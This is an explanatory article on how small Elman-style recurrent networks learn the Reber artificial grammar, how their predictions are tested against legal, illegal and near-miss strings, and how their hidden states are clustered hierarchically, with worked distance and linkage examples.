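# Clustering the hidden states of a small recurrent network: how it is done, what it shows, and why the learned knowledge stays hard to extract

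## The recurrent network, the artificial grammar and what it means to read a state

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next, so earlier items can affect how it responds to later ones. Like any neural network, it consists of units, each holding a number (its activation), and connections between units, each with a weight that scales the number passing along it. Training changes the weights. The finished network contains no rules or tables that a person could look up, so when the training material comes from a few simple rules, the network may follow them perfectly while the people who built it cannot tell how by looking at it.

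Since the late 1980s, researchers have approached the question indirectly. They give the trained network many sequences, record the activations of its internal units after each one, cluster the recordings by similarity, and check whether the clusters correspond to anything in the rules. The classic experiments are by David Servan-Schreiber, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland at Carnegie Mellon University, who from 1988 trained networks with as few as three internal units on a toy grammar borrowed from psychology. Both the network and the grammar are small enough to write out in full.

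### Elman's network

The Carnegie Mellon group took its network from Jeffrey Elman of the University of California, San Diego. He had described it in a technical report in 1988, and the published account is Elman (1990), *Finding Structure in Time*. Elman's concern was how a network should handle time. The usual practice was to present a whole stretch of the sequence at once, with a separate block of input units for each position. That puts a ceiling on the length of a sequence, and it also makes a pattern look quite different when it merely starts later: 011100000 and 000111000 are far apart as vectors, though a person would call them the same burst of three. Elman's network takes one item at a time and gets its own previous internal activations back as extra input. (Michael Jordan had built a network in 1986 that fed back its outputs. Elman fed back the layer in between.)

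Researchers call this design a simple recurrent network. It has input units, output units and a single layer of hidden units between them, "hidden" meaning only that they touch neither the data nor the answer directly. Next to the input units sit the context units, exactly as many as there are hidden units. With x(t) for the input at step t, c(t) for the context units, h(t) for the hidden units and y(t) for the output, one step of processing is:

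```
c(t) = h(t−1)
h(t) = g( W_in · x(t) + W_ctx · c(t) + b_h )
y(t) = g( W_out · h(t) + b_y )
```

The vector h(t) is the hidden state, each W is a matrix of weights, and each b is a list of constant offsets. The function g is typically the logistic function, g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Forcada (2002), in a survey of neural networks as computing machines, writes out the same equations unit by unit.

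The first line copies each hidden unit's activation to its own context unit, through a connection whose weight stays fixed at 1.0 during training. Every context unit connects back to every hidden unit, and training does change those weights, W_ctx. At the start of a sequence there is nothing to copy, so the experimenter sets the context units to a constant (0.5 in Elman's paper, 0 in the fullest of the Carnegie Mellon reports). Since h(t) depends on h(t−1), which depends on h(t−2), and so on, the hidden state can in principle reflect every item in the sequence so far. Whether a particular item has a lasting effect depends on the weights.

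The network is trained to predict the next item. After each item, the training procedure compares y(t) with the item that actually came next, then uses backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, to correct W_out, then W_in and W_ctx. It treats the values on the context units as given, like any other input, and never works out how different weights one step earlier would have produced a more useful h(t−1). As Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland write in their 1988 conference paper, *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, "there is no backpropagation through time". So no error signal reaches back to reward storing information that will matter only three steps later. They also point out that information that does not help with the very next prediction tends to drop out of the hidden state, though less so when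 the network has hidden units to spare.

### The Reber grammar

The toy grammar comes from the psychologist Arthur Reber, who used it in the 1960s to study how people learn artificial grammars. It has six nodes connected by arrows, each labelled with a letter. You produce a string by starting at node 0 and following arrows until you reach node 5, writing down the letter on each arrow you follow.

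| Node | One way on | The other way on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T → 1 | P → 2 |
| 1 | S → 1 | X → 3 |
| 2 | T → 2 | V → 4 |
| 3 | X → 2 | S → 5 |
| 4 | P → 3 | V → 5 |
| 5 | end of string | |

One of the example strings in Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), *Graded State Machines*, the longest write-up of the work, is TSXXTVPS. Its route through the table is

0 –T→ 1 –S→ 1 –X→ 3 –X→ 2 –T→ 2 –V→ 4 –P→ 3 –S→ 5.

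The shortest legal strings, TXS and PVV, have three letters. There is no longest string, because S can repeat at node 1, T can repeat at node 2, and the letters V, P, X lead from node 2 back to node 2. The grammar allows 43 strings of up to eight letters.

When the group generated training strings, it chose between the two legal next letters with equal probability. Even a perfect predictor therefore cannot predict the next letter with certainty, except at node 5, where the string has to end. Elsewhere, it can at best assign a probability of about one half to each legal letter.

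Finding those two letters takes memory, because every letter labels two different arrows. In TSXXTVPS, the first X leads to node 3, where X or S comes next, and the second leads to node 2, where T or V comes next. A network without the context units would have to respond to both Xs in the same way, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues note that it would activate all four of those letters each time. S is a harder case because it completes the string when read at node 3 but not when read at node 1.

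In the table, the current letter and the one before it together always determine the node. XX can only lead to node 2, TX and SX can only lead to node 3, and each of the other pairs that can occur also leads to just one node. There are eighteen such pairs in all, counting the start marker B as a letter. A lookup table of pairs would therefore predict this grammar without a mistake. A perfect score is evidence that the network remembers one earlier letter, and anything else a hidden state holds about the past is more than the task requires.

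### Finite-state machines and equivalent histories

The table can also be used to check whether a string is legal. Used this way, it describes a finite-state machine, which has a finite set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them on each input symbol. Forcada formally defines a machine that accepts or rejects strings as M = (Q, Σ, δ, q_I, F), where Q is the set of states, Σ the alphabet, δ the rule that takes a state and a symbol to the next state, q_I the initial state and F the set of states in which the machine accepts what it has read. For the Reber grammar, δ is the table above, q_I is node 0 and F contains only node 5. Strictly, Q needs a seventh member, a dead state for strings that have already broken the rules.

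Such a machine discards most of the information about its input. One of Forcada's examples has two states and accepts strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. After a million digits, its state records only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, because nothing else about those digits affects whether the machine will accept the finished string.

The same idea defines a state without referring to a machine. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the string uw is legal exactly when vw is legal. In the Reber grammar, T, TS and TSSSS are equivalent because each leads to node 1, and so are P, TXX and PVPX, which each lead to node 2. To determine which continuations are legal, a device needs to store only which group of equivalent histories it has read from, not the exact string.

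Histories have to be compared on every continuation, not just the next letter, as nodes 1 and 3 show. They are different states even though both allow X or S next, so comparing the histories T and TX by the next letter alone would miss the difference. Adding an S to each reveals it, because TXS is a complete string while TS has to continue. Adding an X also separates them, since TXX is followed by T or V, whereas TX is still followed by X or S. No other two nodes allow the same next letters, so the six nodes are six different states, and no machine with fewer states could represent the grammar.

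Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that networks with three hidden units occasionally developed nearly identical hidden states for nodes 1 and 3, and then could not distinguish the first X in a string from the second.

Like δ, the second line of the network's equations computes a new state from the old state and the current symbol. Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000) give this similarity as part of the reason for studying recurrent networks and finite-state machines together. They also cite Stefan Kremer's 1995 proof that Elman's design, with units that are either on or off, can represent any finite-state machine that accepts or rejects strings. *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a set of draft lecture notes, states a similar result for a simple recurrent network with an added output layer and credits it to Marvin Minsky's 1967 work.

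These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, a distinction that Forcada calls crucial. They show even less about what the states of a trained network will look like. A finite-state machine is in exactly the same state after T and after TS. The hidden state of a three-unit network is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and the equations do not require those two sequences to lead to the same point. Still, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, reported that a network trained on strings from the grammar can become a perfect recogniser for it.

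### What there is to read

For the Reber task the network has seven input units, one for each of the five letters and one each for the start marker B and the end marker E. Exactly one of them is on at any step. Seven output units follow the same scheme. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1989), in *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, printed the activations of a network with three hidden units, trained on 200,000 strings, as it read the beginning of BTXXVV:

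| Letter read | Node reached | Context units | Hidden units | Main predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.01, 0, 0.10 | T 0.53, P 0.38 |
| T | 1 | 0.01, 0, 0.10 | 0.84, 0, 0.28 | X 0.56, S 0.39 |
| X | 3 | 0.84, 0, 0.28 | 0.74, 0, 0.93 | S 0.44, X 0.37 |
| X | 2 | 0.74, 0, 0.93 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.99 | V 0.55, T 0.50 |

In each row, the context units hold a copy of the hidden state from the row above. The predictions are right at every step, including the switch between the two Xs. The hidden states after T and after the first X lead to the same pair of predicted letters, as nodes 1 and 3 should, but they differ on the third unit (0.28 against 0.93). That unit is at 0.99 in the next row, where the network has reached node 2, so a high value on it does not by itself identify node 3. The pattern over all three units represents the node, which is why the researchers went on to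 compare whole vectors and build cluster trees from the distances between them.

The network has only 51 weights, not counting the offsets: 21 from the input units to the hidden units, 9 from the context units to the hidden units and 21 from the hidden units to the output units. The grammar's rules are still hard to read from them, because no rule has a weight of its own. When X arrives, the weights from the X unit add the same three numbers to the hidden units whether the string is at node 1 or node 3. The difference comes entirely from W_ctx acting on the pattern in the context units. The rule "from node 1, X leads to node 3" therefore depends on the X weights, the context weights, the offsets and the squashing function together, applied to a pattern that training produced from random starting weights. Renumbering the hidden units would also rearrange the matrices without changing the network's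 behaviour.

A network can be built so that anyone can read its grammar from the wiring. Minsky's construction, as Forcada describes it, gives every combination of state and input symbol its own unit, so a Reber network built that way would have one unit that came on only for an X at node 1. Nothing in backpropagation steers a network toward this layout, and three hidden units are too few for it.

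That leaves behaviour and hidden states as evidence. They bear on three questions that are easy to confuse: what the network does, what information its hidden states contain, and which of that information it uses. We can test what the network does from its inputs and outputs alone, but the answer does not settle how it represents anything. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that networks with more hidden units than they needed sometimes represented one node by two quite different patterns, depending on the route into it, and recognised legal strings just as well.

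A hidden state contains whatever information an observer could work out from it. Even the three-unit network produced slightly different hidden states after the equivalent histories BT, BTS and BTSS, so an observer with precise enough measurements could in principle tell how many Ss the history contained. The grammar does not require that count, and keeping it does not reduce the prediction error. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues attributed the differences to the recurrent wiring itself, and had found traces of the path even in untrained networks.

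It is harder to show that the network uses the information in a hidden state than to show that the information is there. An observer may be able to recover the number of Ss from the state even if that number has no effect on the network's predictions. One way to test for an effect is to alter only that part of the state and see whether the output changes. Another is to find a task in which the right prediction depends on the number. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues took the second approach. They trained a network with fifteen hidden units on strings of at most eight letters, so that one extra S early on could rule out a continuation several letters later, and the network's predictions changed accordingly.

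## Testing what the network predicts before looking inside

A next-letter predictor is better tested against the probabilities of the possible next letters than against the letter that actually came next. The grammar usually leaves two letters equally likely, so a network can't reliably predict which will come, but it can learn their probabilities. Training on squared error pushes its outputs towards those probabilities.

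Take one output unit and hold the pattern on the input and context units fixed. Suppose the unit's letter comes next with probability p, and the unit's activation is a. The target is 1 when the letter comes and 0 when it does not, so the average error and its slope are:

```
E(a)  = p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a²
dE/da = 2a − 2p
```

The slope is zero at a = p. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, who credit the point to David Rumelhart, conclude that the best activation for a unit equals the probability of its letter. At node 1 that means about 0.5 for S, 0.5 for X and 0 for everything else. However long training lasts, the S and X units each still contribute 0.25 to the error on average, so a large remaining error may just mean that the grammar allows more than one next letter.

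The probability p is defined for a fixed pattern, so it is an average over all the histories that produce that pattern. A network that could not distinguish the two Xs would spread its predictions over the successors of both, so the outputs alone can reveal this failure.

### Accepting and rejecting strings

For their main test, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues turned these graded outputs into yes-or-no answers. They trained a network with three hidden units on 60,000 strings of 3 to 30 letters. A letter counted as predicted if its output unit was above 0.3, and the network accepted a string if it had predicted every letter and the end marker. The network accepted all 20,000 strings they then drew from the grammar.

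This is weak evidence on its own. The procedure checked only the unit for the letter that came next, so a network with all seven outputs stuck at 1 would also have passed. Few of the strings were new, either. When every choice is fifty-fifty, TXS and PVV each appear once in eight draws on average, and the 43 strings of up to eight letters make up 82% of all draws. Even the rarest of those 43 should have appeared more than 200 times in training.

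The test therefore needs illegal strings as well. The researchers generated 130,000 strings by picking each symbol at random from the five letters and the end marker, and stopped a string at the first symbol the network had not predicted. About 0.2% of the strings, 260 in all, happened to be grammatical. The network accepted those and rejected all the others. (In the 1988 conference version, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used 70,000 random strings and got the same perfect score.)

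That rules out stuck outputs, but most random strings are very easy to reject. Only two of the six symbols are legal at the start, so two thirds of the strings fail on the first symbol, and 26 out of 27 have failed by the third. The test does include some harder cases. A network that confused the two Xs would wrongly accept the S in TXXS, and about a hundred of the 130,000 strings should have begun that way. The same mistake can occur later, in TXXVPXS, but a test of this size would include that opening less than once on average.

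The last test used a few grammatical strings of more than 100 letters, which went round the grammar's loops many times. The researchers checked every output at every step and found that both legal successors were above 0.3 and no other letter was. No training string had been nearly that long, so the network was extrapolating. Checking all the outputs on a legal string is much more efficient than drawing random strings, because it tests every illegal next letter at once. Long runs of one letter, such as S, are less demanding, however, because a recurrent network that keeps receiving the same input settles into a stable state, as Servan-Schreiber and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper. After that, further repeats of the letter test nothing new.

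### What the 0.3 cut-off hides

A letter counted as predicted if its unit's activation was above 0.3, although the ideal activation is 0.5. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues explain that they trained the network with momentum, where each weight change carries over part of the previous one, and that this occasionally left the units for legal letters below 0.5, sometimes as low as 0.3. They call the cut-off "not completely arbitrary", which seems fair. But since it was low enough to let in every legal letter, it is unsurprising that the network accepted legal strings. The better evidence is that the illegal letters stayed below the cut-off.

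The 0.3 threshold also suits only this grammar. If a node had four equally likely successors, a perfect predictor would give each one 0.25 and fail on all of them. For a later test on strings with an embedded clause, the group scored the ratio between outputs instead.

In the Reber task, the 0.3 cut-off treats predictions of 0.31 and 0.95 as the same, and likewise 0.29 and 0. This can hide small errors, such as those of the three-unit network in the 1989 report by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues. After the first X of BTXXVV, the network correctly favoured S and X, but it also gave V 0.07 and T 0.04. Neither V nor T can follow the first X, though both can follow the second. The network therefore passed at 0.3 without fully separating its predictions for the two Xs. At a cut-off of 0.05, the V would count as an error.

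One remedy is to drop the cut-off and compare activations with probabilities directly. Elman did this with word likelihoods, and the Carnegie Mellon group later used regression on conditional probabilities to follow a network through training. A second remedy is to try several cut-offs, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues do in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The networks they study give every possible next symbol some probability, so someone has to decide how much counts as a prediction.

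A third option is to change the training target. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) describes a target that marks every legal next symbol with a 1, including those that did not come next in the current string. The ideal output for a legal symbol is then 1 however rare the symbol is, so one half is a natural cut-off. The disadvantage is that these targets give the network information about strings it has never seen, whereas the Reber network had only the strings themselves to learn from.

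### A matched pair of histories

One remembered letter is enough for a perfect score on the unrestricted Reber task, so none of the tests above can show a longer memory. For that, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used the network with fifteen hidden units and the limit of eight letters per string. They trained it on 21 of the 43 possible strings and compared its outputs after two histories that differ by a single early S:

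| Letters read | Activation for P | Activation for V |
|---|---|---|
| TSSXXV | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| TSSSXXV | 0.02 | 0.97 |

After TSSXXV there is room for two more letters, so the string can end in V or PS. With an extra S, as in TSSSXXV, there is room for only one more letter, which has to be V. Both histories end in SXXV, so the hidden state must have carried the difference across several identical letters.

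The researchers had first compared TXX, after which the network expected T or V, with TXXVPX, after which it expected only V. They recognized that the network might merely have learned that T never follows PX. It could not have learned that from its training set, where T follows PX in PTVPXTVV and PVPXTVPS. Comparing TSSXXV with TSSSXXV avoids this objection because the letters just before the prediction are the same.

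The training list in the 1989 report by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues includes TSSXXVV, TSSXXVPS and TSSSXXVV. Both histories appeared many times in training, with V and P equally common after TSSXXV and only V after TSSSXXV. The network's outputs match these frequencies. The result shows that the network retained information about an early letter, but does not show that it had learned a length rule it could apply to new strings.

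It also doesn't show what the network remembered. The researchers suggest that it may have kept a full record of the path, or just the preceding letter and a count of letters so far. Comparing its outputs after two strings of equal length could help to distinguish these possibilities. TSSXXV and PTVPXV both have six letters, end in XV and lead to node 4, but in the training set P follows only the first. A network that kept only the preceding letter and a count would have to give the same outputs for both, so a difference would be evidence that it had kept more of the path. Equal outputs would be inconclusive, because the same two letters are legal after both strings and a network that had generalised well should predict them.

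### Strings held out of training

The other 22 strings, which required 165 predictions, tested generalisation more directly. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if any incorrect letter rose above 0.05, a much stricter standard than 0.3, and this happened 10 times. In 10 other cases the network missed one of two letters that the grammar and the length limit both allowed. The remaining 145 predictions, or 88%, were correct.

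I would not compare that figure with the perfect scores of the three-unit network, because the cut-offs differ and the task was much harder. The figure also mixes new predictions with ones covered in training, since every held-out string begins with B and many share several more letters with a training string.

Some of the misses may be due to the training sample. In that sample, P always follows TXXV, so a network that had learned its data perfectly would give V a value close to 0 at that point, and the test would count a miss on the held-out string TXXVV. Treating this as a failure assumes that the network should have learned Reber's grammar with a length limit, but the 21 training strings are equally compatible with a narrower set of rules.

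### A checklist for designing tests

Four kinds of test string cover most of these weaknesses.

| Test strings | For the Reber grammar | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Held out of training | Some of the 43 short strings, scored only at openings that never occurred in training | The network has memorised strings |
| Near misses | TXXS or TXTVV, each one letter away from a legal string | It confuses two arrows that carry the same letter |
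| Longer than any training string | Loops in varied order, with few long runs of one letter | Its state drifts as the string goes on |
| Pairs with one early difference | TSSXXV and TSSSXXV, under the eight-letter limit | It has lost the early letter |

If there is time to add only one thing to a random test, it should probably be near misses, which are illegal strings a single edit away from a legal one. For *MLRegTest* (2023), van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues trained several kinds of network to classify strings from 1,800 languages that finite-state machines can recognise. Half the test strings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. Simple recurrent networks averaged 94.8% on random strings of the same length as the training strings, but 71.4% when the illegal strings were near misses. Using longer random strings lowered the average less, to 85.0%, and combining longer strings with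 near misses lowered it to 66.2%. These networks learned from strings labelled legal or illegal, and many of the languages need more states than Reber's, so the percentages are weak evidence about the Carnegie Mellon networks. They do show how far a score on random strings can overstate what a network has learned.

Illegal strings that closely resemble legal ones are easy to make. Butoi and colleagues apply random insertions, deletions or replacements (usually very few) to a legal string. They then check that the result is illegal, because an edit can turn one legal string into another, as when an extra S turns TXS into TSXS. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) uses a finer scale of difficulty, starting with random strings, then strings within a limited number of edits of a legal one, then strings that are close to legal ones under the language's own structural rules. To test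 the network on longer strings, Butoi and colleagues train it on strings of up to 40 symbols and test it on strings of up to 500.

Testing pairs is useful because a model can get a high next-symbol score even when it has learned very little. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A model that always gives every column a probability of one seventh will predict only legal moves until a column fills up. With 1,000 rows, its next move is valid in more than 99% of states, even though its predictions don't depend on the board.

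Nodes 1 and 3 of the Reber grammar allow the same next letters, so they are a small example of the same problem. Vafa and colleagues avoid it by comparing longer continuations of the histories. They check that the network allows the same continuations after equivalent histories, and that it distinguishes non-equivalent histories by the right continuations.

If a network passed all these tests, we could have some confidence in its behaviour but would still know little about how it worked. The fifteen-unit network that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained on unrestricted strings met the same 0.3 criterion as the three-unit one, after 20,000 strings instead of 60,000, but it differed internally, with more than one pattern for some nodes. Such differences are not limited to networks trained on small grammars. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports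 that recurrent networks trained on one task, with one measure of error, arrived at several structurally different solutions with the same input-output behaviour. Biologists call the same situation in neural circuits degeneracy.

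## Recording hidden states and clustering them by node and context

The three-unit and fifteen-unit networks passed the same behavioural test with different hidden states, so comparing them requires recording those states and looking for groups. The usual tool is hierarchical clustering, which joins the two most similar items and then keeps joining the closest groups until everything is in one tree. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, traces its use on neural networks to a suggestion by Stephen Hanson. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg applied it to NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, and found evidence that the hidden units distinguished vowels from consonants. Elman then used it on simple recurrent networks, though for words he averaged each word's hidden states over many contexts before clustering. The Carnegie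 Mellon group clustered individual states, one for each letter of each string.

### Recording and labelling

Begin by freezing the weights. If training continues while you record, the same string can produce one state at the start of the session and a different one at the end, and the tree will mix the effects of training with the effects of the strings. After that the procedure is short:

```
for each string:
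    set the context units to their usual starting value
    for each symbol, beginning with B:
        h = hidden state after reading the symbol
        store h with its letter, node and path
        copy h to the context units
```

The recorded values should come from the hidden units. The context units still hold the state from one letter earlier, so using them would shift every label by one step. Nothing in the network is random, so the same input history should always produce exactly the same vector. If it doesn't, the weights are still changing or the context units did not return to their starting value.

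The experimenter uses the grammar to label each recorded hidden state with the letter just read, the node reached, and the path taken to that node. The clustering program receives only the vectors, so if it groups all the states for one node together, the labels can't be the cause.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues labeled each leaf of the tree with the whole string and capitalized the current letter. The label pvPs marks the state after PVP, which leads to node 3, where X or S comes next. For the network with the eight-letter limit, they instead numbered the two arrows that carry each letter, so V1 is the V from node 2 to node 4 and V2 is the V from node 4 to the end. They also marked whether the letter came early or late in the string, and wrote the network's predictions in the margin.

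### A worked example

These five hidden states are invented, to keep the arithmetic small:

| History | Letter | Node | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | T | 1 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.20 |
| BTS | S | 1 | 0.15, 0.85, 0.25 |
| BTX | X | 3 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.60 |
| BPVP | P | 3 | 0.25, 0.70, 0.65 |
| BTXX | X | 2 | 0.90, 0.20, 0.10 |

The Carnegie Mellon group measured similarity by Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points:

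```
d(h, k) = sqrt( (h1 − k1)² + (h2 − k2)² + (h3 − k3)² )
```

BT and BTS differ by 0.05 on every unit, so they are sqrt(3 × 0.05²) = 0.087 apart. The ten distances are:

| | BTS | BTX | BPVP | BTXX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 0.087 | 0.424 | 0.515 | 1.068 |
| BTS | | 0.357 | 0.439 | 1.004 |
| BTX | | | 0.122 | 1.049 |
| BPVP | | | | 0.987 |

BT and BTS are the closest pair and join first. The program then calculates the distance from this new group to each remaining state, using a rule called the linkage. Average linkage takes the mean of all distances between members of one group and members of the other. The group is therefore (0.424 + 0.357)/2 = 0.391 from BTX and 0.477 from BPVP. Both distances are larger than the 0.122 between BTX and BPVP, so those two join next. The two pairs join each other at (0.424 + 0.515 + 0.357 + 0.439)/4 = 0.434, and BTXX joins last, at 1.027.

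```
           0.087  0.122        0.434                 1.027
BT    ───────┐
BTS   ───────┴───────────────────┐
BTX   ──────────────┐            ├─────────────────────┐
BPVP  ──────────────┴────────────┘                     │
BTXX  ─────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

Distance runs from left to right in this drawing, and the vertical spacing means nothing. To get clusters from the tree, you cut it at a chosen distance and ignore any joins beyond that point.

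| Cut | Clusters | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | BT, BTS / BTX / BPVP / BTXX | Node 3 splits by path |
| 0.3 | BT, BTS / BTX, BPVP / BTXX | Nodes 1, 3 and 2 |
| 0.6 | BT, BTS, BTX, BPVP / BTXX | Nodes 1 and 3 fuse |

Any cut between 0.122 and 0.434 recovers the three nodes. Cutting at the widest gap between successive joins, a common rule of thumb, would merge nodes 1 and 3, because that gap runs from 0.434 to 1.027. The example places these two nodes close together because they allow the same next letters, but a network has to distinguish them to treat the two Xs differently.

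Tokuda, Comin and Costa (2020), in *Revisiting Agglomerative Clustering*, describe another common strategy, which scores the inconsistency of each join and looks for branches in which every score stays below a threshold. They object that it ignores what the researcher already knows, such as how large the groups should be. With the Reber grammar, the obvious choice would be to use the number of nodes. But a cut chosen to give six clusters will always give six, so the count is not evidence, and the researcher still has to check whether each cluster contains the states of a single node.

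*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) in effect uses a cut just above zero. Every history starts as its own state, and two histories share a state only when their hidden states overlap. This suits a network whose equivalent histories converge, but it would merge none of the five states above.

### Linkage and distance

*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) warns that the clusters depend heavily on both the linkage and the measure of distance. The four standard linkages, for two groups U and V with |U| and |V| members, are:

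```
single:    the smallest distance between a member of U and a member of V
complete:  the largest such distance
average:   the mean of all such distances
Ward:      sqrt( 2|U||V| / (|U| + |V|) ) × distance between the means of U and V
```

Ward's method joins the two groups whose union adds least to the spread of the states around their group means. On the invented states the four linkages build the same tree, with joins at different heights:

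| Linkage | BT and BTS | BTX and BPVP | Nodes 1 and 3 | BTXX with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.087 | 0.122 | 0.357 | 0.987 |
| Complete | 0.087 | 0.122 | 0.515 | 1.068 |
| Average | 0.087 | 0.122 | 0.434 | 1.027 |
| Ward | 0.087 | 0.122 | 0.609 | 1.269 |

A published cut height is of little use without the exact linkage formula. A cut at 0.6 merges nodes 1 and 3 under the first three linkages but not under Ward's. Implementations of Ward's linkage also differ, as *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (2011) discusses. The formula in *Hierarchical clustering with OWA-based linkages, the Lance-Williams formula, and dendrogram inversions* (2023) has no square root. Using it would move the joins to 0.0075, 0.015, 0.371 and 1.610, and a cut at 0.1 would no longer split node 3.

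The results of the linkage methods differ more seriously when a state lies between two groups. Suppose a sixth state falls halfway between BTS and BTX, 0.179 from each. Single linkage then joins nodes 1 and 3 through it at 0.179, and a cut at 0.3 no longer separates them. Average linkage joins the two nodes only at 0.364 and complete linkage only at 0.515, so a cut at 0.3 still separates them. This weakness of single linkage is called chaining, and it matters for recurrent networks because their states can vary gradually from one group to another.

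Single linkage does have advantages. In *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, Carlsson and Mémoli (2010) proved that it is the only hierarchical method that satisfies a certain set of conditions, and that its trees are stable when the distances change slightly. Elsewhere they describe it as widely agreed to have the best theoretical properties. Tokuda and colleagues tested six linkages on data containing only one group, drawn from uniform, normal, exponential and power-law distributions. Many of the methods reported two clusters, but single linkage made this mistake least often. However, *Simulations in statistical physics and biology* notes that outliers easily distort both single and complete linkage, that average linkage improves on them, and that Ward's method often gives the most satisfactory results.

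These findings don't show which linkage method works best for hidden states. Average linkage is a reasonable default, and running one or two others takes very little extra time. If a node's states cluster under one method but scatter under the others, the cluster is weak evidence that the network represents that node.

Some less common linkages can also place a later join at a lower height than an earlier one. Centroid linkage, which uses the plain distance between group means, does this when three states are all 1.0 apart. Two of them join at 1.0, and the third joins at 0.87, its distance from their midpoint, so a cut between those two heights has no clear meaning.

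The measure of distance can change the result as much as the linkage. Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences unit by unit, gives the same tree for the five states but joins nodes 1 and 3 at 0.625 under average linkage, so a cut at 0.6 keeps them apart. A measure based on correlation, 1 − |r|, works poorly here because it puts BPVP at 0.023 from BTXX and 0.027 from BTX. BPVP, a state for node 3, therefore joins BTXX, the state for node 2, first, although the two nodes have no next letter in common. BTXX is high on the first unit and low on the others, BPVP is the reverse, and the absolute value makes opposite patterns count as similar.

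Euclidean distance avoids this, and it suits hidden units that all range from 0 to 1. But it weights every unit equally, including any that barely affect the output. Distances also grow with the number of units. A difference of 0.1 on every unit gives a distance of 0.17 in a three-unit network and 0.39 in a fifteen-unit one, so a cut that works for one network size will not work for another.

### How the sample of strings shapes the tree

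The choice of strings affects which states fill the tree. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues clustered the states from a small random set of grammatical strings, while Kolen used every legal string of up to eight letters. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), which uses clustering to build machines that turn one string into another, combines the training strings with synthetic ones.

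A random string visits node 2 twice on average and each of nodes 1, 3, 4 and 5 once, so random sampling covers the grammar fairly evenly. But it is repetitive, since half of all the recordings for node 1 will be of BT and another quarter of BTS. Reading all 43 strings of up to eight letters produces more than 300 recordings but only 116 different histories, spread very unevenly: 43 end at node 5 and only 6 at node 1. A wide band of leaves for node 5 in such a tree reflects the number of ways to finish a string, so it isn't evidence that the network treats the end as special.

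Repeated histories can also change the heights at which groups join. Single, complete and average linkage still join nodes 1 and 3 at the same heights if you read every string twice. Ward's method weights by group size, so its join rises from 0.609 to 0.862 in the invented example. Keeping one copy of each history avoids the problem.

Exact ties are another problem, and they are more likely if the activations are recorded to only two decimals. When two pairs are equally close, the program has to join one of them first, and the choice can change the tree. *Solving non-uniqueness in agglomerative hierarchical clustering using multidendrograms* deals with this by joining more than two groups at once.

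Omissions from the sample matter more. Without strings that go round the S loop, the tree can't show whether BT and BTS produce different states. Legal strings alone include no examples of the dead state, so the tree can't show which state the network enters after a mistake in the input. Leaving out a node also changes how the rest of the tree looks. If BTXX were missing from the example, the join between nodes 1 and 3 at 0.434 would be the highest in the tree, and a program that stretches the tree to fill the page would draw it as a major division. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues caution readers about this in their 1988 paper, because their program chose the scale of each tree automatically.

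### Three hidden units: one cluster for each node

The tree that made the method well known in this field came from a network with three hidden units. Cleeremans and colleagues published a version made after the network had trained on 60,000 strings, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues later published one made after 200,000. In both, the hidden states fell into groups that matched the nodes of the Reber grammar, whatever letter the network had just read. The cluster for node 5, for example, contained states produced by S and states produced by V. Those letters switch on different input units, so the network must have learned to make the resulting states similar.

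In the activations published in the 1989 report by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, the state after BT is about 0.66 from the state after BTX, which is 0.69 from the state after BTXX. These distances are almost equal, even though nodes 1 and 3 (reached by BT and BTX) allow the same next letters, while nodes 3 and 2 (reached by BTX and BTXX) have none in common. These are only three states, but they suggest that this network kept nodes 1 and 3 much further apart than the invented example does.

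Inside each cluster, the states divided again by the path that led to the node. At node 5, the states for strings ending in VV, PS and SXS formed separate subgroups. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues redrew part of the grammar to show these divisions. In their version, BT, BTS and BTSS lead to three slightly different versions of node 1, and an X from each leads to its own version of node 3. They concluded that the network approximates the finite-state machine.

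How well the clusters appear to match the nodes depends partly on the reader's judgement. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues specify Euclidean distance but describe the rest of the method only as a cluster analysis program, and they judged the groups from the labelled tree instead of reporting a cut. A note in their 1991 paper overstates the method by calling cluster analysis a way of finding the optimal partition. The program builds the tree by making the best available join at each step and never undoes one, so the resulting partition may not be optimal. These issues probably matter little for the main result, because the clusters corresponded clearly to the nodes. They matter more for the small subgroups, where a different linkage could rearrange the branches.

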